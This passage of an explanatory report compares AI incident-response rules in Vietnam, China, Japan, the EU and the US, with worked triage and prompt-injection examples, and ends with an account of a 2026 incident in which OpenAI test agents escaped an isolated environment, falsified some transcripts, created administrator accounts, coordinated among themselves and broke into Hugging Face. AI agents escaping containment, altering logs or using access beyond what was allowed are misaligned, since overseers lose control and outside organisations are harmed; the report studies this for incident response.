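Law firms describe the deadlines differently. Another summary, VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026), gives a single 72-hour limit for serious incidents and places the duty on providers alone. Summaries of earlier drafts may also differ, since MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) describes the final deadlines as looser.

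If the software company learns of Wednesday's injury at 4 p.m. that day, it must report by 4 p.m. on Saturday under VCI Legal's reading. Under the other reading, it might have until the following Wednesday, if permanent heart damage is not "urgent" once the hospitals have stopped using the tool. Only the decree's Vietnamese text can settle this, so a company should have a local lawyer check it before an incident. Until then, the company should plan to report within 72 hours and have the hospital report too, which would satisfy either reading.

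The decree's categories, as Tilleke & Gibbins list them, appear to cover only harm that has already happened, while the law also covers events that merely create a risk. Tuesday's near miss could therefore trigger Article 12 without fitting any of the categories. A decree ranks below a law, so the cautious course is to notify anyway.

Because a provider must preserve logs, it has to save its records before an urgent repair overwrites them. Unlike the EU rules, the AI Law does not require the provider to inform the authorities before altering a system. A repair can therefore start sooner, but officials have less protection against a provider that keeps only favourable logs.

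#### Returning a system to use

Under the decree, a provider must review its system's risk class if a serious incident reveals a higher risk than the provider had assumed. As in the EU, high-risk systems also need a conformity assessment. According to VCI Legal, the provider must repeat this assessment after an incident, whereas Tilleke & Gibbins mention only material changes that affect the original result as a reason to repeat it.

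If VCI Legal is right, Vietnam comes closer than the EU to requiring a test before a system returns to use. But as in the EU, providers may assess many high-risk systems themselves. As of June 2026, the prime minister had not issued the official list of high-risk systems, so it was unclear which systems the test would cover and whether a triage tool would be one of them.

#### The reporting portal

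Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology opened its portal for incident reports on 28 August 2026, according to the government's online newspaper (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2026). Companies can use the portal to report serious incidents, register AI systems and notify the ministry of the systems' risk class. The ministry uses it to publish the results of assessments and penalties.

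For almost four months, companies had reporting deadlines but no portal. Tilleke & Gibbins wrote in June that the government had announced no formal alternative. Companies that report through the portal must still comply with any Vietnamese cybersecurity, personal data or industry-specific rules that cover the incident, including their reporting requirements.

### China's four phases

China's guide to emergency response for generative AI, adopted in September 2025, covers preparation and review as well as the response itself. It addresses both the companies that provide AI services and the departments responsible for handling incidents, so the two sides can work from the same scale of severity. Digital Policy Alert describes four phases:

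| Phase | What a provider should do |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Write a strategy, management plans and measures for each category and level of incident; set up a response team; train staff and hold drills |
| Monitoring and early warning | Plan what to monitor, analyse the data and set up automatic alerts |
| Response | Assess the incident, activate the plan, investigate, handle the incident, restore the service and test it |
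| Review and improvement | Evaluate the arrangements regularly, run simulations and organise what staff have learned |

The preparedness phase includes technical measures such as a knowledge base of security risks, stronger defences against network attacks, and keyword libraries (lists of words for a filter to look for). A keyword filter can stop a chatbot within seconds from repeating a known banned phrase, but it misses the same idea in different words and would not help with a wrong ranking.

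The guide includes testing the service in the response phase, so a provider that follows it must do more than switch the system back on to complete its response. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do not explicitly include this step, although a company could add it to its own plan.

Providers can use routine reporting channels only for level 4 incidents, the least severe of the four levels, so the most important grading decision is between levels 3 and 4. In a borderline case, a provider should report immediately and correct the grade later.

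#### What is binding in China

The guide is not law, and TC260, the standards committee that adopted it, cannot fine a company for departing from it. But the committee prepared the guide to help implement the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have been binding since August 2023. Officials could use the guide as a benchmark when they judge whether a company responded adequately.

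Article 14 of the Interim Measures contains the main duty to act. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further model training, and report to the authorities. If a user is using the service for illegal activities, the provider must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions or ending the service. It must also keep records and report the matter.

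This single article requires containment, repair and notification. It is more specific than Vietnam's about repair because it names training as one method. Training addresses the model's tendency to produce the content, whereas deleting one answer does not. The provider still needs a filter or restriction until training is finished.

The duty is also narrow in other ways. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, so they probably don't cover a triage tool that only hospital staff use. The duty arises only when content is illegal, so an answer that injures someone may not trigger it. Dangerous medical advice from a public chatbot might, because the measures prohibit false and harmful information. China's general rules on cyber incidents may add separate duties when an incident affects a network or its data.

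### Japan's guide to seeing and controlling a fault

Japan's AI Safety Institute published the *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* in January 2026. The AI-IRS, or "AI Incident Response System", is a conceptual framework meant to extend an organisation's existing incident response. It imposes no legal duties, and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not add any for incident response. The Act lets the government study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and advise companies, but it contains no fines.

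The institute starts from the premise that organisations cannot prevent every AI incident, so they must be able to detect one and limit the damage. It finds ordinary incident response insufficient for two reasons:

- **Finding the cause.** Engineers traditionally decide in advance which events a system should log and which count as abnormal. An AI system's output may depend on a document it retrieved, an outside service or a note in its memory, and conventional logs may record none of these.
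- **Choosing what to stop.** Security teams usually isolate a server, a device or an account. An AI fault may lie in one document or one connection to a tool. If staff cannot isolate that part, they may have to shut down everything.

The institute adds that AI "autonomously updates and evolves during operation", which is too sweeping. Many models' parameters stay fixed between releases, and the triage tool changed because people installed an update. The argument is stronger for agents with memories and for systems that retrieve documents, since their behaviour can change while the model stays the same.

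#### Observability and controllability

The framework has two criteria. Observability is the extent to which staff can monitor, in real time, the basis for a system's decisions, its internal state and the flow of data through it. Controllability is the degree to which they can minimise the impact of the system's autonomous behaviour in a given situation. Together they produce four conditions:

| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
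|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe it** | Ideal: they find the fault and stop only the affected part | Limited control: they recognise the fault but cannot intervene |
| **Staff cannot observe it** | Limited observation: they can intervene but don't know the cause, so they tend to stop too much | Unmanaged: the most dangerous condition |

The hospital has limited observation on Wednesday because nobody can see why the tool misranked the patient, though nurses can ignore its rankings. In the earlier worked example, ranking everyone by hand cost $6,000 an hour. Knowing which patients the fault affected would save $5,400 of that.

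One of the institute's hypothetical scenarios shows the same difference. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's FAQ, and its customer-service chatbot starts telling everyone that returns are free. Return requests overwhelm the warehouse. The model's developer and the company that adapted it both report that their parts are working normally, so the company using the chatbot suspends its use of AI. With better observation and control, the system would have detected the altered entry, switched to a backup FAQ and kept answering customers.

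For agents, the institute recommends that staff be able to stop each outside connection, module and write to memory separately. It also suggests a control channel with higher privileges than the agent, so that the channel still works if the agent fails.

#### How would anyone test this?

The institute calls observability and controllability "evaluation criteria" but gives no measurements, scores or pass marks for them. Its checklist for a chief AI officer has five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the officer recognises the need to monitor and control AI. An officer could answer yes to all five without knowing whether the hospital can switch off a single faulty document.

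A hospital could devise its own test. Engineers might put an outdated clinical guideline into a copy of the triage tool, tell staff only that some rankings are wrong, and ask them to find the cause. The time staff take to find the guideline would measure observability. The time they take to remove it, and the number of correct rankings they interrupt, would measure controllability. Repeating the drill with different faults would give a better estimate than one successful drill.

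#### Letting an AI system choose what to stop

The most ambitious part of the framework is "AI as an Incident Judge", an AI system that would infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest part of the affected system to stop. It would work from a detailed record of the affected system's models, data, tools and their dependencies. In another of the institute's scenarios, an incident judge finds mislabelled training data, isolates the affected parts and restores the model before any person intervenes.

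Speed is a good argument for this. But a judge that reads an agent's logs also reads any hostile instructions in them, so the attack that misled the agent might mislead the judge too. The judge might also shut down too little, because a minimal shutdown is safe only if the judge has identified the cause correctly. As with other automatic blocks, a person should still decide on the restart.

The institute also proposes a common format for information about AI systems, a shared protocol for what to isolate and how to recover, and an early-warning network. These would help when several companies each blame another's component, but they are still only proposals, so a hospital that adopted the framework today would have to negotiate access to records with its own suppliers.

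### Who is bound, and what is left open

| | Vietnam | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has a binding duty** | Developers, providers, deployers and users of almost any AI system | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Nobody under AI-IRS |
| **What they must do** | Repair, suspend or recall the system; notify, record and cooperate | Stop, remove and correct illegal content, and report it | Nothing under AI-IRS |
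| **What guidance adds** | Reporting deadlines and log preservation, through a binding decree | Preparation, monitoring, service testing and review | Ways to trace a fault and isolate it |
| **What remains open** | How fast "urgently" is, which measure to choose and who acts first | Harmful output that is not illegal | How much observation and control is enough |

As written, Vietnam's approach protects the triage patient best, because it covers ordinary errors as well as attacks and banned content. But a general order to suspend a system does not give anyone the technical means to suspend only part of it. If the company can only switch off the whole tool, responding urgently to a fault that affects a tenth of the patients will disrupt care for all of them.

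Japan's framework addresses this problem, but it is voluntary. Vietnam makes part of the same idea compulsory. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene, and requires deployers to keep that ability during use. It does not specify how quickly staff must be able to intervene, or how small a part of the system they must be able to stop.

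## How do these duties differ from those after a cyberattack?

Most AI guidance grew out of incident response for cyberattacks, and Japan's framework extends the cyberattack response that organisations already have. The legal duties differ more. Cybersecurity laws typically require a first report within hours of an attack or failure that compromises a computer system or its data, even if nobody is physically harmed. AI laws more often allow days and usually depend on whether an AI system contributed to harm, though a single event can trigger duties under both.

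### From four phases to six functions

NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is a standard reference for security teams. The 2025 edition replaced the four-phase cycle of 2012 with the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general list of security outcomes. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the work before an incident, which is to set policy, learn which systems and risks the organisation has, and protect those systems. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. NIST (2025) wrote in its announcement of the revision that all six play vital roles in incident response.

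The change involves more people in the response. Nelson says the guide was originally meant to help organisations build a new function, whereas the 2025 edition treats incident response as integral to their security strategy. A purchasing manager who requires the software company to give notice of model changes would now be contributing to incident response, even if they never join an emergency call.

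| Step | 2012 cycle | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Detection and analysis | Detect; incident management under Respond |
| Contain | Containment, eradication and recovery | Mitigation under Respond |
| Investigate | Detection and analysis; evidence gathering during containment | Analysis under Respond |
| Remediate | Containment, eradication and recovery | Eradication under Respond; restoration under Recover |
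| Communicate | No phase of its own | Communication under Respond and Recover |
| Review | Post-incident activity | Improvement under Identify |

Neither edition has a step that clearly covers remedying harm to people outside the organisation. A hospital could restore every server and close the incident while patients whom its tool ranked wrongly remained untreated.

The US agencies' ten practices show how much AI guidance borrows from cybersecurity. NIST, NSA and CISA cite the Cybersecurity Framework or another existing guide for nine of the ten technical measures in practice 1. The exception is the advice to give agents instructions that state the scope and limits of their task. Conventional security has little equivalent, because tools such as firewalls don't have to interpret natural language.

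### The deadlines compared

The table lists cybersecurity and data-protection rules first, then AI rules. NIS2 covers important sectors such as energy and health, DORA covers financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital components. CIRCIA is a US law on critical infrastructure.

| Rule | First report due | Later reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
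| **Cybersecurity and data** | | | |
| China's 2025 measures | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for other network operators | Review within 30 days of resolution | In force since November 2025 |
| DORA (EU) | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware | 72 hours after the first report; final report a month later | Applies since January 2025 |
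| NIS2 (EU) | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month later | Applies through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix for an exploited weakness, or a month later for a severe incident | Reporting duty applies since September 2026 |
| GDPR Article 33 (EU) | 72 hours | In stages if necessary | Applies since 2018 |
| CIRCIA (US) | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Updates | Final rule pending at the White House in November |
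| **AI** | | | |
| China's guide for generative AI | Immediately for levels 1 to 3 | Depends on the provider's plan | Voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No fixed series | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Vietnam's Decree 142 | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 5 working days, on one reading | 15 days | In force, with extra time for older systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Complete report after an initial one | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest |
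| EU code for the most capable models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No fixed series | In force since January 2026 |

Short reporting deadlines may apply only to serious incidents. China's shortest deadlines cover only the top three of its four severity levels. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) lists conditions that usually put an incident in the lowest of those three, including a leak of more than a million people's personal information, direct losses above 5 million yuan, or a complete interruption of critical infrastructure for more than ten minutes. A Chinese hospital that lost 900 patients' notes would probably not have to report it under these measures,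 whereas a European hospital would probably have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, because the GDPR requires notice unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

A reporting duty can take years to come into force, as CIRCIA shows. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where the rule was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents to CISA, although companies may owe reports to other regulators. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text is not public, so nobody outside government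 knows how far CISA narrowed the proposal after complaints about its scope.

### Why hours for one and days for the other?

An early report of a cyberattack is useful even before anyone understands the attack. The intruder may be using the same method against other organisations the same day, and those organisations can start blocking a suspicious internet address as soon as they know it. When CISA released a new reporting form, the agency's Chris Butera said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". The victim may also get help. Under NIS2, the authority or response team that receives an early warning should reply within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the victim asks for it.

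A report under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act goes to an authority that decides whether a product may stay on sale, so the authority needs to know what harm occurred and whether the product contributed. After a cyberattack, a security team can see that a server is encrypted long before it knows who encrypted it, but a doctor may need several days to connect a patient's heart damage to an AI system's ranking.

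The AI Act's deadlines also resemble those in an older product law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which sets limits of 10 and 15 days, and two days for a serious threat to public health. Those limits suit a device that fails in one patient while the maker checks whether the fault is isolated, but are less suitable for software when the maker updates every copy at once. Monday's update reached 31 hospitals overnight, as quickly as malicious software might have.

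Deadlines for AI incidents aren't always longer than those for cyberattacks. New York's 72-hour limit and California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger are as short as many cybersecurity deadlines, while US health-privacy rules give a hospital up to 60 days to tell patients about a data breach. Laws that require both a first warning and a considered account of harm can set a short deadline for the warning and allow more time for the account.

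### What carries over

Most organisations can build on their existing cyber response plans. Hengesbaugh (2026), a data and cybersecurity lawyer, writes in the opinion piece *Thought for the week* that many have tested these plans in exercises and real attacks, but few have updated them for AI incidents. Four parts of the plans need only modest changes.

The first difference is that an AI incident requires a person who can judge the harm, as well as the usual person in charge, technical lead, lawyer and someone to handle communication. A security engineer can confirm that the triage tool's server has not been compromised, but only an emergency doctor can judge whether the tool's rankings are safe.

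Organisations can also rehearse for AI incidents as they do for cyberattacks, but the exercises should start differently. A security drill often starts with an alarm that everybody accepts as an incident, whereas an AI drill could start with one doubtful ranking and no alarm, so that staff practise deciding whether they have an incident. IQT runs such exercises as 60-minute role-plays about a fictional system.

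Security teams already know how to copy records, restrict access to them and note who handled each copy. *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation for IQT (Brennen, 2026), includes this "chain of custody" among nine topics for an AI response policy. Another topic is how to reproduce and verify an incident. To do this, the AI team must save additional items, such as prompts and model versions, and run a case many times instead of once.

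Staged reports work for both cyberattacks and AI incidents. If a Chinese network operator does not have all the facts by its deadline, it may send a preliminary report identifying the affected system and describing the incident, its current impact and the steps taken. The later review covers the cause, the damage, who was accountable and how well the response worked. An AI provider could use almost the same form, with extra fields for the model version and the groups of people affected.

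Brennen's main addition is a short-term containment plan for every AI system, written before deployment. The plan sets out what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause, which can take weeks. Security plans contain similar instructions for an infected computer, but they usually rely on the organisation being able to disconnect it and use another. A second copy of the hospital's triage tool would have the same fault as the first.

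### What does not carry over

#### There may be no attacker

In IQT's 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95 per cent did not involve an attacker. The incidents came from public media reports and predate today's language models and agents, so the figure is a poor estimate of the share of incidents without an attacker today. Companies may also be better at hiding attacks than visible malfunctions. Even so, it would be unwise to design an AI response plan mainly for attacks.

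Existing response plans often assume an attacker. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a consultancy's guide, argues that the old four-phase cycle assumes a human adversary who steals a password, moves through the network and leaves traces. On CISA's new form, released on 9 November 2026, respondents state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The form describes activity using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The triage tool's error fits none of the four categories.

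Legal definitions of a cyber incident are sometimes broader than the reporting forms. China's definition includes defects in software and hardware, and NIS2 can cover an accidental outage. But the triage tool incident involved no outage or leak, so most cyber rules still would not cover it.

#### Eradication has no clear meaning for a learned behaviour

To eradicate malicious software, a team deletes the files, closes the route the intruder used and searches other machines for the same files. The search can fail, but the team knows what to look for. When a language model tends to underestimate how serious certain symptoms are, the team has no equivalent file to delete. The tendency may depend on billions of parameters that also produce the model's correct answers.

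Engineers can filter out the behaviour, give the model different instructions or retrain it, then estimate how often the error still occurs. They cannot truthfully report that the behaviour is gone, however many test cases the model passes. It is better to close an AI incident when the error rate is within a limit that the people responsible for patients accepted in advance, with monitoring to check that it stays there.

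Some attacks on AI create the same difficulty. If someone poisons a model's training data, the security team can remove the poisoned records, but the model has already learned from them. The developer must then restore a version trained before the attack or retrain the model.

#### The harm may be a biased decision

Security teams usually grade an incident by the systems and data it affects, but bias can occur without compromising either. For example, a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants may break employment law even though every file remains confidential, accurate and available.

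Integrity of information, one of the three things that cybersecurity protects, mainly means in practice that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the information. The ranking doesn't fit this meaning because it was wrong from the moment the tool produced it, though one could argue that a wrong ranking also damages integrity. Broadening the definition would bring some AI errors into cyber reporting, but it would send medical or employment questions to people trained to trace intrusions.

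#### The fix may belong to another company

Customers often wait for a supplier to repair ordinary software, but they can usually choose when to install the repair and can keep an old version for testing. With a hosted AI model, the developer controls when the repair takes effect and whether the old version stays available. *SoK* finds that existing AI and cybersecurity frameworks give operators of critical infrastructure limited guidance on models that a vendor controls.

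The paper's example is an electricity company that uses a vendor's AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker alters a document that the assistant retrieves, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, and the response is delayed because it is unclear what the vendor and the operator must each do. Disconnecting one server would not remove the advice from tools that had already copied it.

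Cyber law partly addresses divided responsibility by having suppliers share information about incidents. China requires network operators to use contracts or other means to make their service providers report incidents promptly and help with the official report. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for a hospital must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay. Neither duty obliges the supplier to retrain a model.

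### What NIST plans to change

NIST published *IR 8621*, its report on the May 2026 workshop, on 2 November 2026. The report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. In its announcement, NIST describes the findings as participants' views on current practice, gaps in preparedness and response, and the roles of the organisations involved. NIST gives no date there for its planned update of SP 800-61.

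NIST may cover AI incidents in more than one guide. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed a workstream for each of their two categories of incident. One would update cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI, and the other would develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a particular focus on national security and public safety. The NIST agenda divided the practitioners' discussions the same way. If NIST keeps that focus, a malfunction that injures one patient could receive little attention.

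Nelson raised the harder question of what should count as an AI incident. AI can be the target of an incident, a tool for deceiving people, or a way for attackers and defenders to do more work. If only the attacker uses AI, the victim may need just ordinary cybersecurity guidance for a faster attack. An update that treated every such attack as an AI incident would be too broad to help a team whose own model has failed.

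The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework's six functions to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Its separate tables for Respond and Recover list AI-specific considerations and proposed priorities for each area. A hospital could use the first area to prepare for an attack on its triage tool, and the second if it let an AI system sort security alerts. But the Profile is about cybersecurity, so it is not a plan for responding when the triage tool produces a wrong ranking without being attacked.

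The Profile's status has changed little since December 2025. NIST held a workshop on it in January 2026, where participants raised concerns about governance, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, and the Profile's stability over time. NIST still listed the Profile as a draft alongside *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), published that August.

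### One event, two sets of duties

Suppose a later version of the triage tool can read referral letters and reply to the sender. At 2 a.m. on a Monday in October 2028, an attacker emails a European hospital a letter containing a hidden command (a "prompt injection"). The tool obeys and sends back the notes of 900 patients. The command also disrupts the rankings, and one patient waits four hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

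The hospital's security team discovers the leak at 10 a.m. on Monday, and the hospital tells the software company at once. On Wednesday, doctors conclude that the wrong ranking probably contributed to the injury and tell the company the same day. This example assumes the tool is a medical device, its design is new enough for the AI Act to cover it, and the other deadlines have not changed since 2026.

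| Latest time | What must happen | Who must do it | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, without undue delay | Suspend the tool and inform the company and the AI authority | Hospital | AI Act, Article 26 |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Send an early warning to the national cybersecurity team or authority | Hospital | NIS2 |
| Thursday, 10 a.m. | Notify the data-protection authority | Hospital | GDPR, Article 33 |
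| Thursday, 10 a.m. | Send a fuller notice to the cybersecurity team or authority | Hospital | NIS2 |
| Saturday of the second week | Report the injury | Company | Medical Device Regulation |
| Tuesday of the third week | Report a possible breach of fundamental rights | Company | AI Act, Article 73 |
| A month after the fuller notice | Send a final report | Hospital | NIS2 |

Three of these duties depend on judgement. The NIS2 rows apply only if the incident is significant, which a leak of 900 people's medical notes probably is. The Article 73 row applies only if the leak counts as a breach of fundamental rights, and it is unclear whether 900 patients is "large scale" under the Commission's draft guidance. The hospital must also tell the patients if the leak puts them at high risk. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply because it excludes medical devices.

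The deadlines therefore start at different times. The hospital's cybersecurity and data-protection deadlines run from Monday morning, while the company's deadline for reporting the injury runs from Wednesday, when it learns of the harm. A team that opened a separate file for each law could easily give different authorities different start times, so the hospital and the company should keep one shared timeline and draw every report from it.

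The two responses can also conflict. A security engineer will want to delete the letter and install a filter for hidden text immediately. Under the draft's interpretation, the company may have to inform the AI authority before installing the filter, because the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That brief notice would be due on Monday, two weeks before the Article 73 report. Meanwhile, the hospital can disconnect the tool from its email system and save the letter, which stops the leak and preserves the evidence.

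This event doesn't fit neatly into NIST's proposed categories. Prompt injection is an attack on an AI system, so it belongs in the cybersecurity workstream. The second category excludes harm caused by a security compromise, even though the injured patient needs the same care whether an attacker or a faulty update caused the wrong ranking. A team could follow the cybersecurity guidance fully and never look for the other patients, unless that guidance also tells responders to trace people harmed by the system's decisions.

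If the same attack happened in December 2026, the two AI Act rows would not apply, but the rest of the table would. Cybersecurity, privacy and medical-device laws already cover most of this event. If instead a faulty update caused the injury and no data leaked, the GDPR row would not apply either, and probably not the NIS2 rows, leaving only the company's report about the injury.

### The EU plan for a single reporting point

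The European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in November 2025, as part of a second Digital Omnibus on data, privacy and cybersecurity. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. An organisation would submit its information once, and the system would pass it to each authority entitled to receive it. The plan covers reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR, and the EU's laws on critical entities and electronic identity.

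The same proposal would extend the GDPR's deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. The current rules apply until the European Parliament and the member states adopt the changes.

In the example, the hospital could send its GDPR and NIS2 notices through one system. The proposal's list includes neither the AI Act nor the Medical Device Regulation, so the company would still report the leak and the injury separately. Adding these two laws would be useful because all the authorities need the same timeline, but a shared form would not settle who must report or which harms count.

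Putting the reports in one place also creates risks. The reports may describe unrepaired weaknesses, which would make the system attractive to attackers. An outage could delay reports under several laws at once. ENISA would need strong access controls and a fallback for when the portal is down.

The United States has a similar problem and no single portal. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements. However well it fits, the rule would not cover AI malfunctions unless they also caused a cyber incident.

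## What did companies do after real incidents?

Companies were responding to AI incidents long before most of these duties existed, and the broadest evidence of what they did comes from the press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, first published in March 2026 and since revised) used 9,705 entries from three public databases: 7,027 from the OECD's incident monitor, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. For each entry, the study used the first news article that the database linked.

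A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed what companies, courts and others did after the incident. It found no response in 2,803 articles, though some of these may not have described an AI incident. It then labeled almost all the other entries with up to five of 32 types of response. The researchers took 23 of these types from an existing catalogue of safety measures, which covers governance, technical security, daily operations and transparency. They added nine for responses in the articles that the catalogue did not list separately, such as lawsuits, compensation and denials.

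| Response in the article | Share of entries, lowest to highest of the three databases |
|---|---|
| Courts, police or regulators acted | 34–45% |
| Somebody investigated the incident | 30–43% |
| Somebody reported it or shared information about it | 29–42% |
| The company restricted the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or limits on selling the system | 13–16% |
| Training, or support for staff, users or victims | 11–17% |
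| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

The table does not show that companies left three-quarters of faulty systems running, because some incidents leave a company nothing to switch off, such as when a lawyer files a brief with cases that a chatbot invented. Companies also make many repairs without announcing them, while lawsuits and fines are public and make news. Using only the first article about each incident also misses later repairs. Denial is probably more common than the table suggests, since a company's silence seldom produces an article.

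The labels are fairly consistent. Two people independently labelled 300 of the entries, and each person's labels matched the model's more closely than they matched the other person's. But both people worked from the model's list of actions, not from the articles, so this check could not reveal actions the model had missed. Separately, a second AI model rated 87 per cent of 375 listed actions as faithful to the articles.

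A larger problem is that the study counts promises as well as actions. The news site CNET told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, after many of the AI-written articles were found to contain errors. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Air Canada said it would update a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, but paid him nothing until a tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812. Popchanovska and colleagues do not claim to measure whether any response worked.

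News articles also rarely show when a company first noticed a fault or how long it took to act. For one incident in July 2026, both the attacker's developer and the victim have published those dates.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out through weaknesses in a software service they shared. They then found login credentials exposed online and used them to break into Hugging Face.

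The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How the companies responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave one another messages in the shared service and reach the internet | A team at OpenAI notices some of this, but the leaders of incident response still don't grasp it in early July |
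| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network | OpenAI's staff on call trace the activity to a test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the shared service | OpenAI takes the service offline, saves its storage, revokes credentials and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | Agents reach the internet again within about a day |
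| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert at OpenAI | OpenAI stops the tests, discovers the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

#### Assessment and containment

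OpenAI assessed the incident late. On 27 June its responders already knew that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but they let the test continue, and OpenAI shut it down only 23 days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted these early signals, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. Under the rule used for the triage tool, even a modest chance of serious harm would have justified a pause, because pausing a test disrupts little. The staff on call may have been judging whether the activity was an outside attack, which it was not.

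OpenAI's containment on 5 July was quick but too narrow. It blocked the routes that the agents had used and removed the shared credentials, but it did not address the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The same kinds of models went back to the same kinds of tasks and found a different weakness. OpenAI had strengthened its controls before restarting, as the US agencies would recommend three months later, but that wasn't enough because it had treated the incident as a fault in one piece of software.

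The second containment was much stronger. Within hours on 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI then blocked the test from running anywhere and cut off the research environment's outbound connections. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload involving the research model's family. But on 29 July it found one more version still running, which suggests it lacked a complete list of where its models were in use.

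Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. It closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

#### Evidence

Hugging Face and OpenAI both saved a lot of evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, or about 17,600 over roughly four and a half days according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI saved the compromised service's storage on 5 July and a copy of the message board on 20 July.

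Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse its log, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It used an open-weight model instead and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it, which costs little for a company that has the hardware.

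OpenAI's records had gaps and some false entries. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none showed the time of each action. In about 7 per cent, agents had made the transcript show one command when they had run another. These were small, obvious tests of the technique, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received.

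#### Investigation

OpenAI investigated its own incident, with the security firm CrowdStrike among its advisers. It also invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

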